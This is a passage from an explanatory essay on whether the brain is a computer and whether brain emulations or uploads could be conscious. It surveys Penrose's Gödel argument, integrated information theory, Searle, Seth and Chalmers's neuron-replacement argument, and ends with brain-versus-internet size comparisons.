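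Eliasmith doubted that any of this amounts to a rival theory of cognition. The Turing machine defines an exact class of systems, and mathematicians have proved that it is equivalent to other definitions. The governor, by contrast, is one physical device, and nobody has stated what a brain would need in order to be relevantly similar to it. Eliasmith also objected that van Gelder reserves "computation" for the manipulation of symbols, although researchers who build neural networks have always described their work as computational. Van Gelder's main example for higher cognition was a model of decision-making by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, but it modeled the decision to eat, and Busemeyer and Townsend wrote that neurons carry out its computations.

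William Bechtel, another philosopher, disputed the claim about representation. The throttle responds to the angle of the arms, which works only because the angle reliably indicates the speed, so he saw no reason to deny that the angle represents the speed. The blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), whose author had long liked van Gelder's argument, concedes that Bechtel may have a point.

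Van Gelder's view, if correct, would refute the symbol-manipulating version of (b). He accepted that digital computers can calculate the behaviour of systems that are not computers, such as the solar system, so his view is compatible with (a). His best example gives some support to (c), the claim that a description coarser than molecules is enough, because Kelso's equation describes the switch between finger movements with a single variable.

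### Hardware and software

The laptop picture of mind uploading assumes that a brain has something like software. On a laptop, people can delete one program and install another without changing the circuits. The neuroscientist Anthony Bell pointed out in 1999 that engineers have to arrange this deliberately, by giving a computer a physical set-up "designed not to interfere with its logical set-up" (quoted by Brette). Bell thought that brains have no such division.

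In an artificial network, the modeller decides what counts as the program. The units' activity changes as the model runs, while the connection strengths stay fixed until the modeller or a training procedure changes them. In a brain, activity and connection strengths both change as it works, through the same general kind of physical process. Cells also keep rebuilding their proteins and synapses, so it is hard to identify anything fixed enough to count as the hardware.

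If Bell and Brette are right, nobody will ever move a mind the way we move files off a laptop, because the brain contains no such files. Their point also makes it easier to hold a view like neuroscientist Anil Seth's, who argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

But an emulation doesn't need a file. Programmers who emulate an old games console reproduce the behaviour of its chips as well as the game on the cartridge. Someone emulating a brain could likewise treat synaptic strengths, and anything else that changes, as further variables to update. Programs that train artificial networks already alternate between calculating activity and calculating connection strengths. The argument from inseparability therefore does not weaken (a).

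It is a stronger objection to (c). We know that a laptop's stored bits are enough because engineers built it that way, but we have no such assurance about a brain. Still, the separation is partly a matter of speed. A nerve pulse takes about a millisecond, while lasting changes at a synapse typically develop over minutes or longer. Some synapses temporarily strengthen or weaken within a fraction of a second, but a model with fixed connections might still be good enough to simulate how someone catches a ball. An upload would need connections that change, because it would have to keep learning as the person did.

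### Biological computationalism

In 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed keeping the word "computation" for brains but changing its meaning. They call their view biological computationalism and describe it in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). They argue that the brain's computation is hybrid, that its scales cannot be separated, and that the brain's limited energy supply shapes how it computes.

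"Hybrid" means that discrete events and continuous processes affect each other. Neurons fit this description because a pulse either happens or doesn't, but it arises from voltages and chemical concentrations that vary smoothly, and it changes them in turn. Computers can still simulate this. In a common textbook model, a cell's voltage climbs smoothly with its input until it reaches a threshold, when the model records a pulse and resets the voltage. A program calculates the smooth part in small steps and applies the reset when it is due. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* suggests that such abrupt changes are useful, because a purely continuous system has trouble with instructions such as "if *x* is above 0, do this, otherwise do that", where switching between the two is itself a break in continuity.

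Milinkovic and Aru call the brain's scales inseparable, meaning that ion channels, the branches of single neurons, circuits and whole-brain activity all shape one another. On this view, no level is the algorithm with everything below it merely implementing it. In their words, "the algorithm is the substrate". If that holds throughout the brain, (c) is false.

A neural circuit's overall behavior doesn't always seem to depend on the exact settings of its parts. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. Over 400,000 versions produced a realistic rhythm, some of them with very different settings. The settings still matter, since about 98% of the versions failed, and the result may not apply to the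 human cortex, which is far more complex.

The third feature is energy. Milinkovic and Aru argue that the brain's tight energy limits influence how it learns, what it can represent and which patterns of activity are stable. They may well be right, but a programmer can include the energy supply as a variable, so that a simulated neuron fires less when its supply runs low, even if the computer has plenty of electricity.

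Milinkovic and Aru would say that such a program only simulates the brain's functions, whereas a brain computes by unfolding in physical time. They do not insist on living tissue, and think a new kind of machine might have the right organization. If they are right, (a) survives, (b) survives in a revised sense, and (c) fails. Claim (d), about consciousness and identity, would also fail, at least for the consciousness of ordinary digital computers. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* offers the reply that a physical difference between a process and its simulation does not by itself show that biology is necessary, because the two may still perform a similar function.

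### Continuous signals and noise

A more general worry about digital models is that every digital copy of a brain must leave something out, because a voltage can take infinitely many values while a digital number can take only finitely many.

A digital simulation of a brain must round off continuous quantities such as voltage, but the lost detail may be too small for the brain itself to use. Channels in a neuron's membrane open and close at random, and synapses sometimes release nothing when a pulse arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that a cell's voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and jitters randomly by about 0.5 millivolts. A 12-digit binary number can distinguish 4,096 levels, which over that range are about 0.024 millivolts apart. That gap is about a twentieth of the jitter, so no other cell could reliably act on the differences lost in rounding. If 12 digits turned out to be too few,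 a programmer could use 24.

If brain activity is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences quickly become large ones, small errors in a model will soon make it behave differently from the original brain. But the original brain would also behave differently if it were restarted from the same state with different random noise. A model can't be expected to predict which word a person will choose tomorrow if noise in the person's own brain could change the choice. It can still be accurate if its range of possible behavior matches the person's.

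This reply works for errors as random as the noise, but errors that always point the same way accumulate faster. After *n* steps, independent random errors of typical size σ add up to about σ√*n*, while a constant error ε adds up to *n*ε. A constant error a tenth as large as the noise matches the accumulated noise after 100 steps. This could matter in the fly's compass, for example, where a slightly wrong connection strength makes the bump drift whenever the fly stops turning. Some of what looks like noise may also be signal that experimenters haven't learned to read, especially if many cells fluctuate together.

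The noise reply therefore supports (a) against the objection that brains are continuous. Modellers still need to get the average strength of a synapse right, and the reply doesn't establish (c), because noise in one quantity is no reason to ignore another.

### Stored memories and old metaphors

In his widely read 2016 essay *The empty brain*, the American psychologist Robert Epstein argues against describing the brain in terms of storage and processing. He writes that scientists will never find a copy of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in anyone's head. In a passage quoted in Belshaw's *Your brain is not a computer*, he says that learning a song changes the brain in an orderly way that later allows the person to sing it. On this view, the brain does not store or retrieve anything. When Epstein asked a student to draw a dollar bill from memory, she produced a crude sketch, although she had seen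 thousands of bills. He also cites baseball players, who catch a high ball by running so that it keeps a constant visual relationship to its surroundings, without calculating where it will land. According to Patheos' *The brain is NOT a computer* (2016), he concludes that people will never download their minds into the internet.

But Epstein's description of learning a song also fits a laptop. A laptop with a symphony on its drive contains no music, only patterns of charge or magnetism that let it play the symphony under certain conditions. Epstein's dollar bill example shows that human memory discards most of the detail, as many compressed computer files do. There is also direct evidence that brains store something that deserves to be called a memory. In 2012 researchers at MIT labelled the cells that were active in part of a mouse's brain while it learned to fear a box. When they later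 switched on those cells with light in a different box, the mouse froze. The baseball player's method is a rule for turning what the eyes receive into leg movements, so it isn't clear why it should count against computation.

Complex systems researcher David Krakauer replied to Epstein on neuroscientist Sam Harris's podcast, as reported in Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016). He accused Epstein of confusing mathematics and mathematical models with metaphors. Information in the technical sense is a reduction in uncertainty, which researchers can measure in a brain, and Krakauer credits information theory with making cochlear implants possible. His reply is a good answer to the claim that brains don't process information, but it supports (b) less well, because engineers can also measure information in a telephone line.

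If Epstein's essay succeeded, it would refute (b), but it wouldn't refute (a) or rule out uploading. An orderly change in the brain is a physical change, so an emulation that reproduced it should be able to sing the song.

Epstein also expects the computer metaphor to be abandoned, as earlier ones were. In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (2021), the British biologist Matthew Cobb traces how scientists likened the nervous system to a telegraph network, then a telephone exchange, and later a wiring diagram. According to Science News' *‘The Idea of the Brain’ explores the evolution of neuroscience*, Cobb thinks the computer metaphor has been useful but takes the objections to it as a sign that its end is near.

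History gives a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute any of the four claims. The telegraph was a poor model of thinking, yet nerves carry electrical signals over long distances. Turing's definition of computation describes a kind of procedure, so it still applies when a particular machine becomes outdated.

Cobb makes a stronger claim about emergence, in which a whole behaves in ways that its parts do not. In a passage quoted in *Brains Are Not Computers* (2020), he writes that weak emergence, in which the behaviour follows from the rules the parts obey, "cannot explain the activity of even the simplest nervous systems". If this were true in principle, someone could copy every cell and synapse and still not get a working brain, which would rule out (c) and uploading as people usually imagine it. It is nearly true that scientists have not yet explained any nervous system this way, but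 the claim that they cannot do so in principle fits badly with the fly's compass, where the bump follows from the way the cells excite and inhibit one another.

### Chirimuuta on simplification

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta thinks most neuroscientists interpret successful computational models literally: if a model fits the data, then the brain performs that computation. She accepts that such models are useful but questions this inference. Her example in *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models* is David Marr, who modelled certain cells in the retina with a formula that blurs an image slightly and picks out places where brightness changes sharply. Marr held that the cells compute this formula, while Chirimuuta holds only that they are like something that does.

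*Your Brain Is Like a Computer* argues that the comparison with computers simplifies the brain by letting researchers divide its features into those that are "for information processing" and those that are "mere metabolic support", and then ignore the second group. This division may be convenient but not reflect a real difference in the brain.

Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, replies that people simplify in the same way when they describe actual computers. A pocket calculator can add only numbers that fit its display, while addition applies to every pair of numbers, yet nobody says that the calculator is merely like something that adds. A programmer's code also simplifies what the machine does, because another program, the compiler, heavily reorders and rewrites the code before the machine runs it.

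Chirimuuta replies to Sprevak that we know calculators compute because people built them to match the formula. Evolution had no reason to keep function separate from material, and in living things the two tend to depend closely on each other. She compares brain models to weather simulations, which predict a storm without reproducing it. She allows that brains may be closer to analog computers, in which function and material are less separate than in digital ones.

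Sprevak is right that simplification alone is no evidence against (b), but Chirimuuta is also right that a good fit is not enough to establish it. Experiments like the ones on the fly are important because they test the proposed mechanism as well as its output. Chirimuuta's comparison with the weather does not undermine (a). Her challenge to (c) is more serious, since the details that modellers leave out could be the ones that explain what their models can't do. In 2021 she suggested two such limits, consciousness and learning from a single example. The second is less convincing now, because language models can pick up many tasks from one example in a prompt.

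### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose's argument is the only one here that would refute (a). If it works, no computer can reproduce everything a brain does, however much detail the programmer includes. Like Lucas, Penrose starts from Gödel's theorem, but in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he states the argument in terms of programs that never stop.

Suppose that mathematicians use a single procedure, *A*, to establish that programs never stop, and that a computer could also follow *A*. All the programs that take a whole number as input can be put in a numbered list, and *C*_q(*n*) is program number *q* running on the number *n*. Given *q* and *n*, *A* stops only when it has established that *C*_q(*n*) runs forever. Suppose also that *A* is sound, meaning that it is never wrong.

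1. Give *A* the same number twice. *A*(*n*, *n*) depends on one number, so it is itself a program on the list. Call it program *k*, so that *A*(*n*, *n*) is the same computation as *C*_k(*n*).
2. Now let *n* be *k*. Then *A*(*k*, *k*) is the same computation as *C*_k(*k*).
3. If *A*(*k*, *k*) stopped, *C*_k(*k*) would run forever, because *A* is sound. But they are one computation, which can't both stop and run forever.
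4. So *C*_k(*k*) runs forever, and *A* never establishes that it does.

A reader who has followed the steps knows something that *A* can't establish. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not rely on any procedure they could know to be sound, and he thinks the best explanation is that their understanding isn't computation.

This argument has the same weakness as Lucas's, since the reader knows that *C*_k(*k*) runs forever only if she knows that *A* is never wrong. Real mathematicians make mistakes, and if their brains run an algorithm, it probably errs sometimes too. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, and that what matters is what they can see in principle. But the way they correct one another could also be an algorithm that nobody knows to be sound.

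The argument also does not identify any ability that brains have and every program lacks. A programmer who trusts *A* can write a second program that does what *A* does and also reports that *C*_k(*k*) runs forever. The second program will fail to report some other computation that runs forever, but a third program can report that one, and so on.

To show that brains can solve problems that computers can't, someone would have to find people solving an undecidable problem, one that no program answers correctly in every case. An example is telling whether any given program will stop. People can tell for many programs, but so can other programs. A person who could tell for every program could settle a conjecture that generations of mathematicians have tried and failed to settle. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742, in effect, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A simple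 program can try the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception, so anyone who could tell whether it stops would know at once whether the conjecture is true.

Penrose also needs a physical process that could do what no algorithm can. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that it takes place in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states involved would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second, far too soon to affect a nerve pulse, though Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions. Even longer-lived states wouldn't be enough, because a quantum computer may be much faster than an ordinary one on some problems but computes only functions that a Turing machine can compute. Penrose therefore has to assume that quantum theory is incomplete and that the missing part is not computable.

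## The view that intelligence can be computed but consciousness may not be

Some people accept that machines may become far more intelligent than humans but doubt that running a program could make a machine feel anything. They think that even a computer running a perfect working copy of someone's brain might complain of toothache without being in pain. In that case, claim (a) would be true, but claim (d), that the level of description which determines what a brain does also determines its consciousness, would be false.

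The view depends on separating what a system does from what it experiences. Seth defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. He uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 definition of consciousness, under which a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is probably something it is like to be a bat, but not a stone.

If a program simulates a chess player accurately enough, its moves will beat real opponents. Seth thinks much of intelligence is like this, so that a good enough simulation of it is actual intelligence. He allows that some forms of intelligence may depend so closely on living bodies that no computer will ever simulate them well enough.

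The neuroscientist Christof Koch adds a clinical reason to separate intelligence from consciousness. In the abstract of a talk, *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, he cites patients whose cases suggest that intelligence and self-monitoring depend on the front of the cortex, while experience depends on the back. Other researchers give the front a larger role in consciousness. Even if Koch is right about the anatomy, it shows only that intelligence and consciousness can be separated in a living brain, and does not establish which of them a computer could have.

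The opposing view is computational functionalism, which holds that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the material. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury typically causes and that makes a creature wince and want it to stop. Computational functionalists add that the causes and effects that matter are steps in a computation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a report on how to assess consciousness in AI, lists three assumptions behind this view: the relevant brain activity is computable, real hardware could run a simulation of it, and the simulation would preserve whatever organization the mind depends on. The dispute is mostly about the third assumption.

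Computational functionalism has prominent supporters. According to Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Chalmers argued in 2023 for about 25% confidence that AI would be conscious within a decade, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. Seth describes his own view, biological naturalism, as a minority position. It holds that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not provide.

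### Searle on simulation

In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the book prescribes and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

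The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, like a processor, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Functionalists can say that there would then be two minds in one head, and that we can't infer from the man's ignorance whether the other mind understands. Both this response and the case itself sound absurd. With a rule book as complicated as a brain, the man might need millions of years to process a single sentence, so it is hard to know how far to trust an intuition about the case.

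Searle also argued that simulating a brain would not by itself produce consciousness. He regarded consciousness as a biological feature of the brain, caused by processes in and between its cells, much as digestion is a feature of the stomach. A computer that simulates every chemical reaction in a stomach still can't digest a pizza. Digestion requires acids and enzymes, or something else with the same power to break down food. Searle thought that consciousness likewise requires the brain's "causal powers", but not necessarily neurons, since another material might have the same powers, just as a plastic heart can pump blood.

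The stomach example shows that a simulation doesn't always produce the thing it simulates. But sometimes it does, as with Chalmers's simulated computer, so we need to know whether consciousness is more like digestion or more like computing. Seth accepts this, and holds that a simulation is guaranteed to produce what it simulates only if that thing is itself a computation. Saying that a simulation is not the real thing therefore restates the disagreement without settling it. A popular reply, that a simulated storm would feel wet to simulated people standing in it, doesn't settle it either, because, as Seth points out, it assumes that the simulated people feel something.

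Still, very few of the things we can simulate are computations, so it seems fair to ask functionalists why we should think consciousness is one of them. Searle's account is also incomplete, because he never identified which of the brain's causal powers matter for consciousness.

### Seth on life and time

Seth tries to fill this gap. He starts with the theory that the brain perceives by guessing. The brain predicts the signals it should be getting from the senses, compares them with the signals it gets, and uses the errors to improve its guesses. Seth thinks what we consciously see is the brain's current best guess about what is out there.

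The brain also predicts the body's internal state, such as its heart rate and blood oxygen, mainly to control it. When a person stands up, for example, blood pressure has to rise briefly to prevent fainting. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are what these predictions feel like to us. That would explain why emotions and moods feel good or bad, unlike the perceived shape of a coffee cup, since the predictions concern how well the body is doing.

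He then extends the argument down to single cells. Unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself, a cell continually rebuilds its own parts and the membrane around them. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production. Seth connects it to perception through the free energy principle, which says that anything that keeps itself in existence must stay within a narrow range of states. It can do this by minimising a quantity that, under certain mathematical assumptions, amounts to the error in its predictions. If so, metabolism and perception are in some sense the same process, and there is no point at which the living material stops and the computation begins. Seth concludes that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some sense, though it need not be made of carbon. He doesn't claim that every living thing is conscious.

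The part about emotion plausibly explains why human experience is the way it is, but it doesn't show that experience requires a metabolism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives the functionalist reply that self-maintenance may be a feature of our consciousness without being a feature of consciousness in general. Seth acknowledges that the free energy principle is disputed and says he has no knock-down argument. He also points out that everything most people agree is conscious is alive. But until the twentieth century everything that could play chess was alive too, so this pattern doesn't show that consciousness requires life.

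In a 2026 essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth adds an argument about time. An algorithm stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between steps, because only their order matters. A living thing can't pause like that, because it would decay. Seth also says that experience flows rather than jumping from one state to another.

The flow of experience is weak evidence about the mechanism, since a film made of 24 still pictures a second also looks smooth. Functionalists can also require a conscious program to keep pace with the world, as a robot must to catch a ball. Those who don't would have to accept the awkward conclusion that if someone ran a brain emulation with a thousand years between steps, the emulated person would experience an ordinary afternoon and notice nothing odd.

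Seth also argues that people who hope to upload themselves come close to contradicting themselves. If simple models of neurons were enough, he says, it would be natural to think that the mind is a computation. But people who call for extremely detailed models are conceding that other things matter, so they should no more expect to exist in the simulation than expect a weather simulation to produce hail inside the computer. However, needing a detailed model doesn't imply that the mind is more than a computation. Emulators of old games consoles sometimes have to copy the exact timing of the chips because some games rely on it, and those games are still programs. A brain might need a detailed model because its computation is complicated.

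### Integrated information theory

The psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which Koch has long supported. Tononi starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being a single whole, and looks for physical systems with matching features. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, beyond what they would do separately, rather than on life or computation.

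A toy case shows the idea. Two switches, A and B, are each either on or off, and at every step each one copies the other. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will certainly be off and B on. Now cut the wire from B to A and let a coin toss decide A's next state. The probability of that same outcome falls from 1 to 1/2. The theory measures the loss, written φ (phi), roughly as

$$\varphi = p\,\log_2\frac{p}{q}$$

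where *p* is the probability of the next state with the system intact and *q* is its probability after the cut. Here φ = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1. The full theory makes the same calculation for the past as well as the future, takes the smaller result, and uses whichever cut does the least damage.

Suppose instead that B copies A but nothing runs from B back to A. Cutting from B to A then changes nothing, so *p* equals *q* and φ is 0. The same is true of any network in which signals only run forward, however large. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that for anything a conscious system with feedback does, there could be a system without feedback that does the same and isn't conscious.

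On this theory, a set of parts is conscious if its φ is above zero and higher than that of any overlapping set. The theory measures how conscious the set is by a second number, capital Φ, which is the total strength of all the causes and effects that its parts specify, alone and in combination. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reproduces two networks of six on-off units each. The network whose connections run mostly forward has a Φ of 0.48 ibits (intrinsic bits), and the densely interconnected one has a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

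*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a system and a computer that simulates it. The system has four on-off units, P, Q, R and S, connected in loops, with fixed rules for what each does next. The computer is about as simple as a programmable machine can be, with 117 logic gates that make up its clock, memory and other parts. With the right program, it produces the same outputs as PQRS.

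PQRS forms a single whole with a Φ of 391.25 ibits. This is high for four units because they can form 15 different groups, and the theory also counts the many ways in which the causes and effects of these groups overlap. The computer is much bigger but isn't a single whole. Tononi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Only what exists can cause* that its φ is zero because it can be divided without losing anything. Small pieces of it, such as the clock and the memory registers, do have some φ. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives a figure of less than 6 ibits for the computer, which presumably belongs to these pieces. The pieces stay the same whatever program is running, so a computer simulating PQRS would have the same small experiences, if any, as a computer simulating something else.

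Findlay and colleagues argue that the result holds whatever system the computer simulates, possibly including the neurons of a human brain. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, compare this to gravity, since a computer can simulate a giant star without bending the space around the computer.

The PQRS example shows what integrated information theory implies about computers, but someone who rejects the theory has no reason to think that PQRS is conscious. The example is also incomplete as an argument against functionalism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that the computer matches the outputs of PQRS but goes through different internal steps, so a functionalist who cares about the steps could agree that the two differ. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a view of this kind. It requires the internal mechanism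 to match, including what it would have done in other circumstances, and the matching parts must actually produce the system's behavior. A giant table of stored answers would fail, while an ordinary computer might pass or fail depending on how its hardware and software are organized.

Some limited evidence supports the theory. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons, but people can lose it without losing consciousness. Tononi and colleagues attribute this to its wiring, which mostly runs forward through separate modules. In dreamless sleep, when people are not conscious, cells in the cortex affect one another less effectively. But nobody has calculated Φ for a brain. Albantakis (2025) explains in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* that exact calculations are feasible only for very small networks, because the number of possible cuts grows so fast with the number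 of parts.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised perhaps the most damaging objection. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he recalls his argument that, under Tononi's theory, a large enough version of a simple error-correcting circuit would be far more conscious than a human being. Tononi replied with a 14-page defence of the "conscious grid", accepting that very simple circuits can be conscious. This conclusion seems hard to accept from a theory that begins with what is supposed to be obvious about experience. However, functionalists have to accept that a man with a rule book could create a second mind.

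### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers published the best-known argument for functionalism about consciousness in 1995. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon devices. Each device responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. The argument has two parts. The first, about "fading qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red), aims to show that the person would stay conscious:

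1. Suppose that the person is conscious at the start, and that the all-silicon version at the end is not.
2. Then consciousness must either vanish at some point or fade away gradually.
3. If it vanished, replacing a single neuron would make the difference between a rich inner life and none, which is hard to believe.
4. If it faded, someone halfway through would watch a basketball game, see the bright red shirts as a faint pink, and sincerely say that they were bright red. He would think as clearly as ever and be wrong about almost everything he was experiencing.
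5. That is hard to believe too, so the silicon version is probably conscious.

This leaves open whether its experiences are the same. Perhaps silicon sees blue where neurons see red. Chalmers's second part, "dancing qualia", is meant to rule this out:

1. If the experiences at the two ends differ, there must be two stages, no more than a tenth of the brain apart, between which the difference is noticeable.
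2. Build the silicon version of that tenth as a backup, next to the neurons it copies, and add a switch.
3. When someone flips the switch back and forth, an apple in front of the person changes from red to blue and back again.
4. The person can't notice. Noticing would change what he thinks or says, and the two circuits have exactly the same effects on the rest of the brain.
5. It is hard to believe that colours could dance before someone's eyes without his noticing, so the experiences are probably the same.

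Both parts of Chalmers's argument assume that a clear-headed person couldn't be so wrong about his own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see, seem to be a counterexample, but Chalmers can reply that their reasoning is impaired, while the person with silicon neurons reasons perfectly well.

According to Seth, Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on living material, then experience will change during the operation, and there is no reason the person should notice.

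Biological naturalists can consistently say that a half-silicon person would be half wrong about their own experience, since they already think an all-silicon copy would be wrong when it said it was in pain. But if, as their view implies, reports and beliefs about experience can stay the same while the experience changes or disappears, it is harder to explain why anyone should trust such reports from ordinary people.

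Integrated information theory is compatible with much of what Chalmers says. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Devices wired together just as the neurons were might therefore be conscious. The theory conflicts with Chalmers's view when one computer runs the whole brain as a program. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) used variations on the replacement story to criticise the theory's rejection of functionalism.

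### Whether a silicon neuron could be exact

Seth's main objection is that nobody could make a silicon device that behaves exactly like a neuron, so the operation could never begin. His favourite example is a 2023 proposal by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels that neurons fire some of their pulses to protect themselves. When a cell uses too little energy, damaging by-products of its metabolism can build up. Firing a pulse uses energy, which helps to prevent this. Seth infers that a perfect silicon replacement would need a silicon metabolism, which silicon isn't suited to.

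Functionalists reply that a replacement neuron only has to match what other neurons respond to. A pulse that protects the cell reaches the next cell as a pulse like any other, so the device must fire at the right moments but doesn't need to contain any harmful chemicals. It could keep a running estimate of how much of them the original cell would have contained, and fire when the estimate got too high. Chintaluri and Vogels made their case with computer models of a cell's energy supply, so they have already written down a version of this rule.

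The philosopher Rosa Cao gives a harder example: nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use as a signal and that passes straight through cell membranes. A silicon device would have to detect the gas at a huge number of places, and presumably release it too while any nearby living neurons still responded to it. This is a serious practical obstacle to replacing neurons one at a time. It is less of an obstacle to emulating a whole brain, because the gas would be one more quantity to calculate and there would be no living cells to respond to it.

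The match doesn't need to be perfect. As with digital models of the brain, random errors smaller than the neuron's own noise should make no difference to the neighbouring cells.

Seth replies that we learn little about the real world by imagining devices that we have good reason to think are impossible. That is fair if they are impossible, but so far his examples show only that a good substitute would be difficult to build and would have to keep track of more than pulses. They count against leaving metabolism out of a model, but they don't show that a model can't include it.

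### Whether an experiment could decide

Engineers could test whether substitutes work by replacing some neurons in an animal and checking whether the neighbouring cells and the animal's behaviour carry on as before. Seth mentions a related test of whether a coarse description of brain activity predicts what happens next as well as a more detailed one does. If it does, that would support claim (c).

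Neither test would show whether a successful copy felt anything. If the copy is good enough, functionalists and their opponents predict the same behaviour, including the same remarks about feelings. A volunteer with a working silicon visual cortex wouldn't help either, because he would say that everything looked normal whichever side was right. If he said that colours had faded, the obvious explanation would be that the device had failed to copy the neurons. Surgeons could put his own neurons back and ask him what it had been like, but he would have formed the same memories whichever side was right.

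*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) raises the same difficulty for integrated information theory. We don't know whether outside observation can confirm that a system has an inner life. If a system with feedback and one without it behave identically, it is hard to see what could confirm the theory's claim that only the first is conscious. Albantakis accepts that researchers can validate theories of consciousness only through our own experience, in healthy adults who can report it.

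Such tests can still be informative. For instance, integrated information theory predicts that silent neurons can contribute to an experience if they are able to fire, and researchers are testing this. But a functionalist could accept a positive result, because which computation a system performs also depends on what its parts would have done in other circumstances.

The biologist Nick Lane has proposed that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. If a drug could remove consciousness this way while leaving every signal between neurons unchanged, that would be strong evidence for Seth's side. But because her neurons were signalling as usual, the patient would still say she was awake, and researchers couldn't tell from her report that she had lost consciousness. The most anyone can hope for is probably indirect evidence, from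 a theory that explains human consciousness so well that people are willing to trust it about machines.

### What it would mean for the three predictions

| View | Brain emulation on an ordinary computer | Silicon hardware wired like a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Conscious if it performs the right computation | Conscious if it performs the right computation |
| Searle | Not conscious just by running the program | Conscious only if it has the brain's causal powers |
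| Seth | Probably not conscious | Probably not conscious unless it is also, in some sense, alive |
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious as a whole | Conscious if its causal structure is right |

None of these views rules out superintelligence. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues accept that digital computers may in principle emulate anything conscious humans do. If so, a machine could outdo every human scientist without experiencing anything. Its lack of experience would matter a great deal in deciding how to treat it, since a thing that feels nothing can't suffer, but wouldn't make it less capable.

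The dispute matters most for mind uploading. If Searle, Seth or Tononi is right, an upload on an ordinary computer could remember a person's childhood, comfort her family and insist that it was happy to be alive without being conscious, and her friends would have no way to find out. Integrated information theory leaves open a more difficult kind of uploading, in which engineers physically build the brain's connections instead of describing them in software. Whether a conscious copy would be the same person is a further question.

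How merging with a machine would affect a person's consciousness depends on what the machine does. A living brain that sends questions to a computer and gets answers back can stay conscious on any of these views. Replacing large parts of the brain with computers is riskier, because on Seth's view, and on Tononi's if the replacements are ordinary computers, the person's experience might shrink while she went on talking normally. Integrated information theory also holds that overlapping systems can't both be conscious, so if a brain and a device became integrated enough, they would have one experience between them and the person's separate consciousness would end.

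## Comparisons between the brain and the internet

Scientists talking to the public have often compared the brain with the internet to convey how large a computer the brain would be. Four of these comparisons, made between 2010 and 2024, spread widely. One rated the brain as larger, one rated the internet as larger, and the other two rated them as about equal. The results differ mostly because the scientists counted different things.

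### Switches and transistors

In *New imaging method developed at Stanford reveals stunning details of brain connections* (Goldman, 2010), the Stanford neuroscientist Stephen Smith says that one synapse may contain about 1,000 molecular-scale switches, and that a single human brain has more switches than all the computers, routers and internet connections on Earth. He presumably meant molecules that can flip from one state to another. He was describing a study in which his team stained thin slices of mouse cortex with antibodies to 17 synaptic proteins to count the synapses and sort them by type, but the team did not count switches.

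Smith estimated that the human cortex has more than 125 trillion (1.25 × 10^14) synapses. At 1,000 switches per synapse, that is about 1.25 × 10^17 switches.

Three years later, Koch estimated that the internet had about 10,000 times more transistors (electronic switches) than the brain had synapses. In a 2013 WIRED interview quoted by Carvalho (2014), he said that the internet contained about 10 billion computers, each with a couple of billion transistors in its processor. That gives a total of 2 × 10^19 transistors, which Koch rounded down to "at least 10^19" and compared with 10^15 synapses in the brain.

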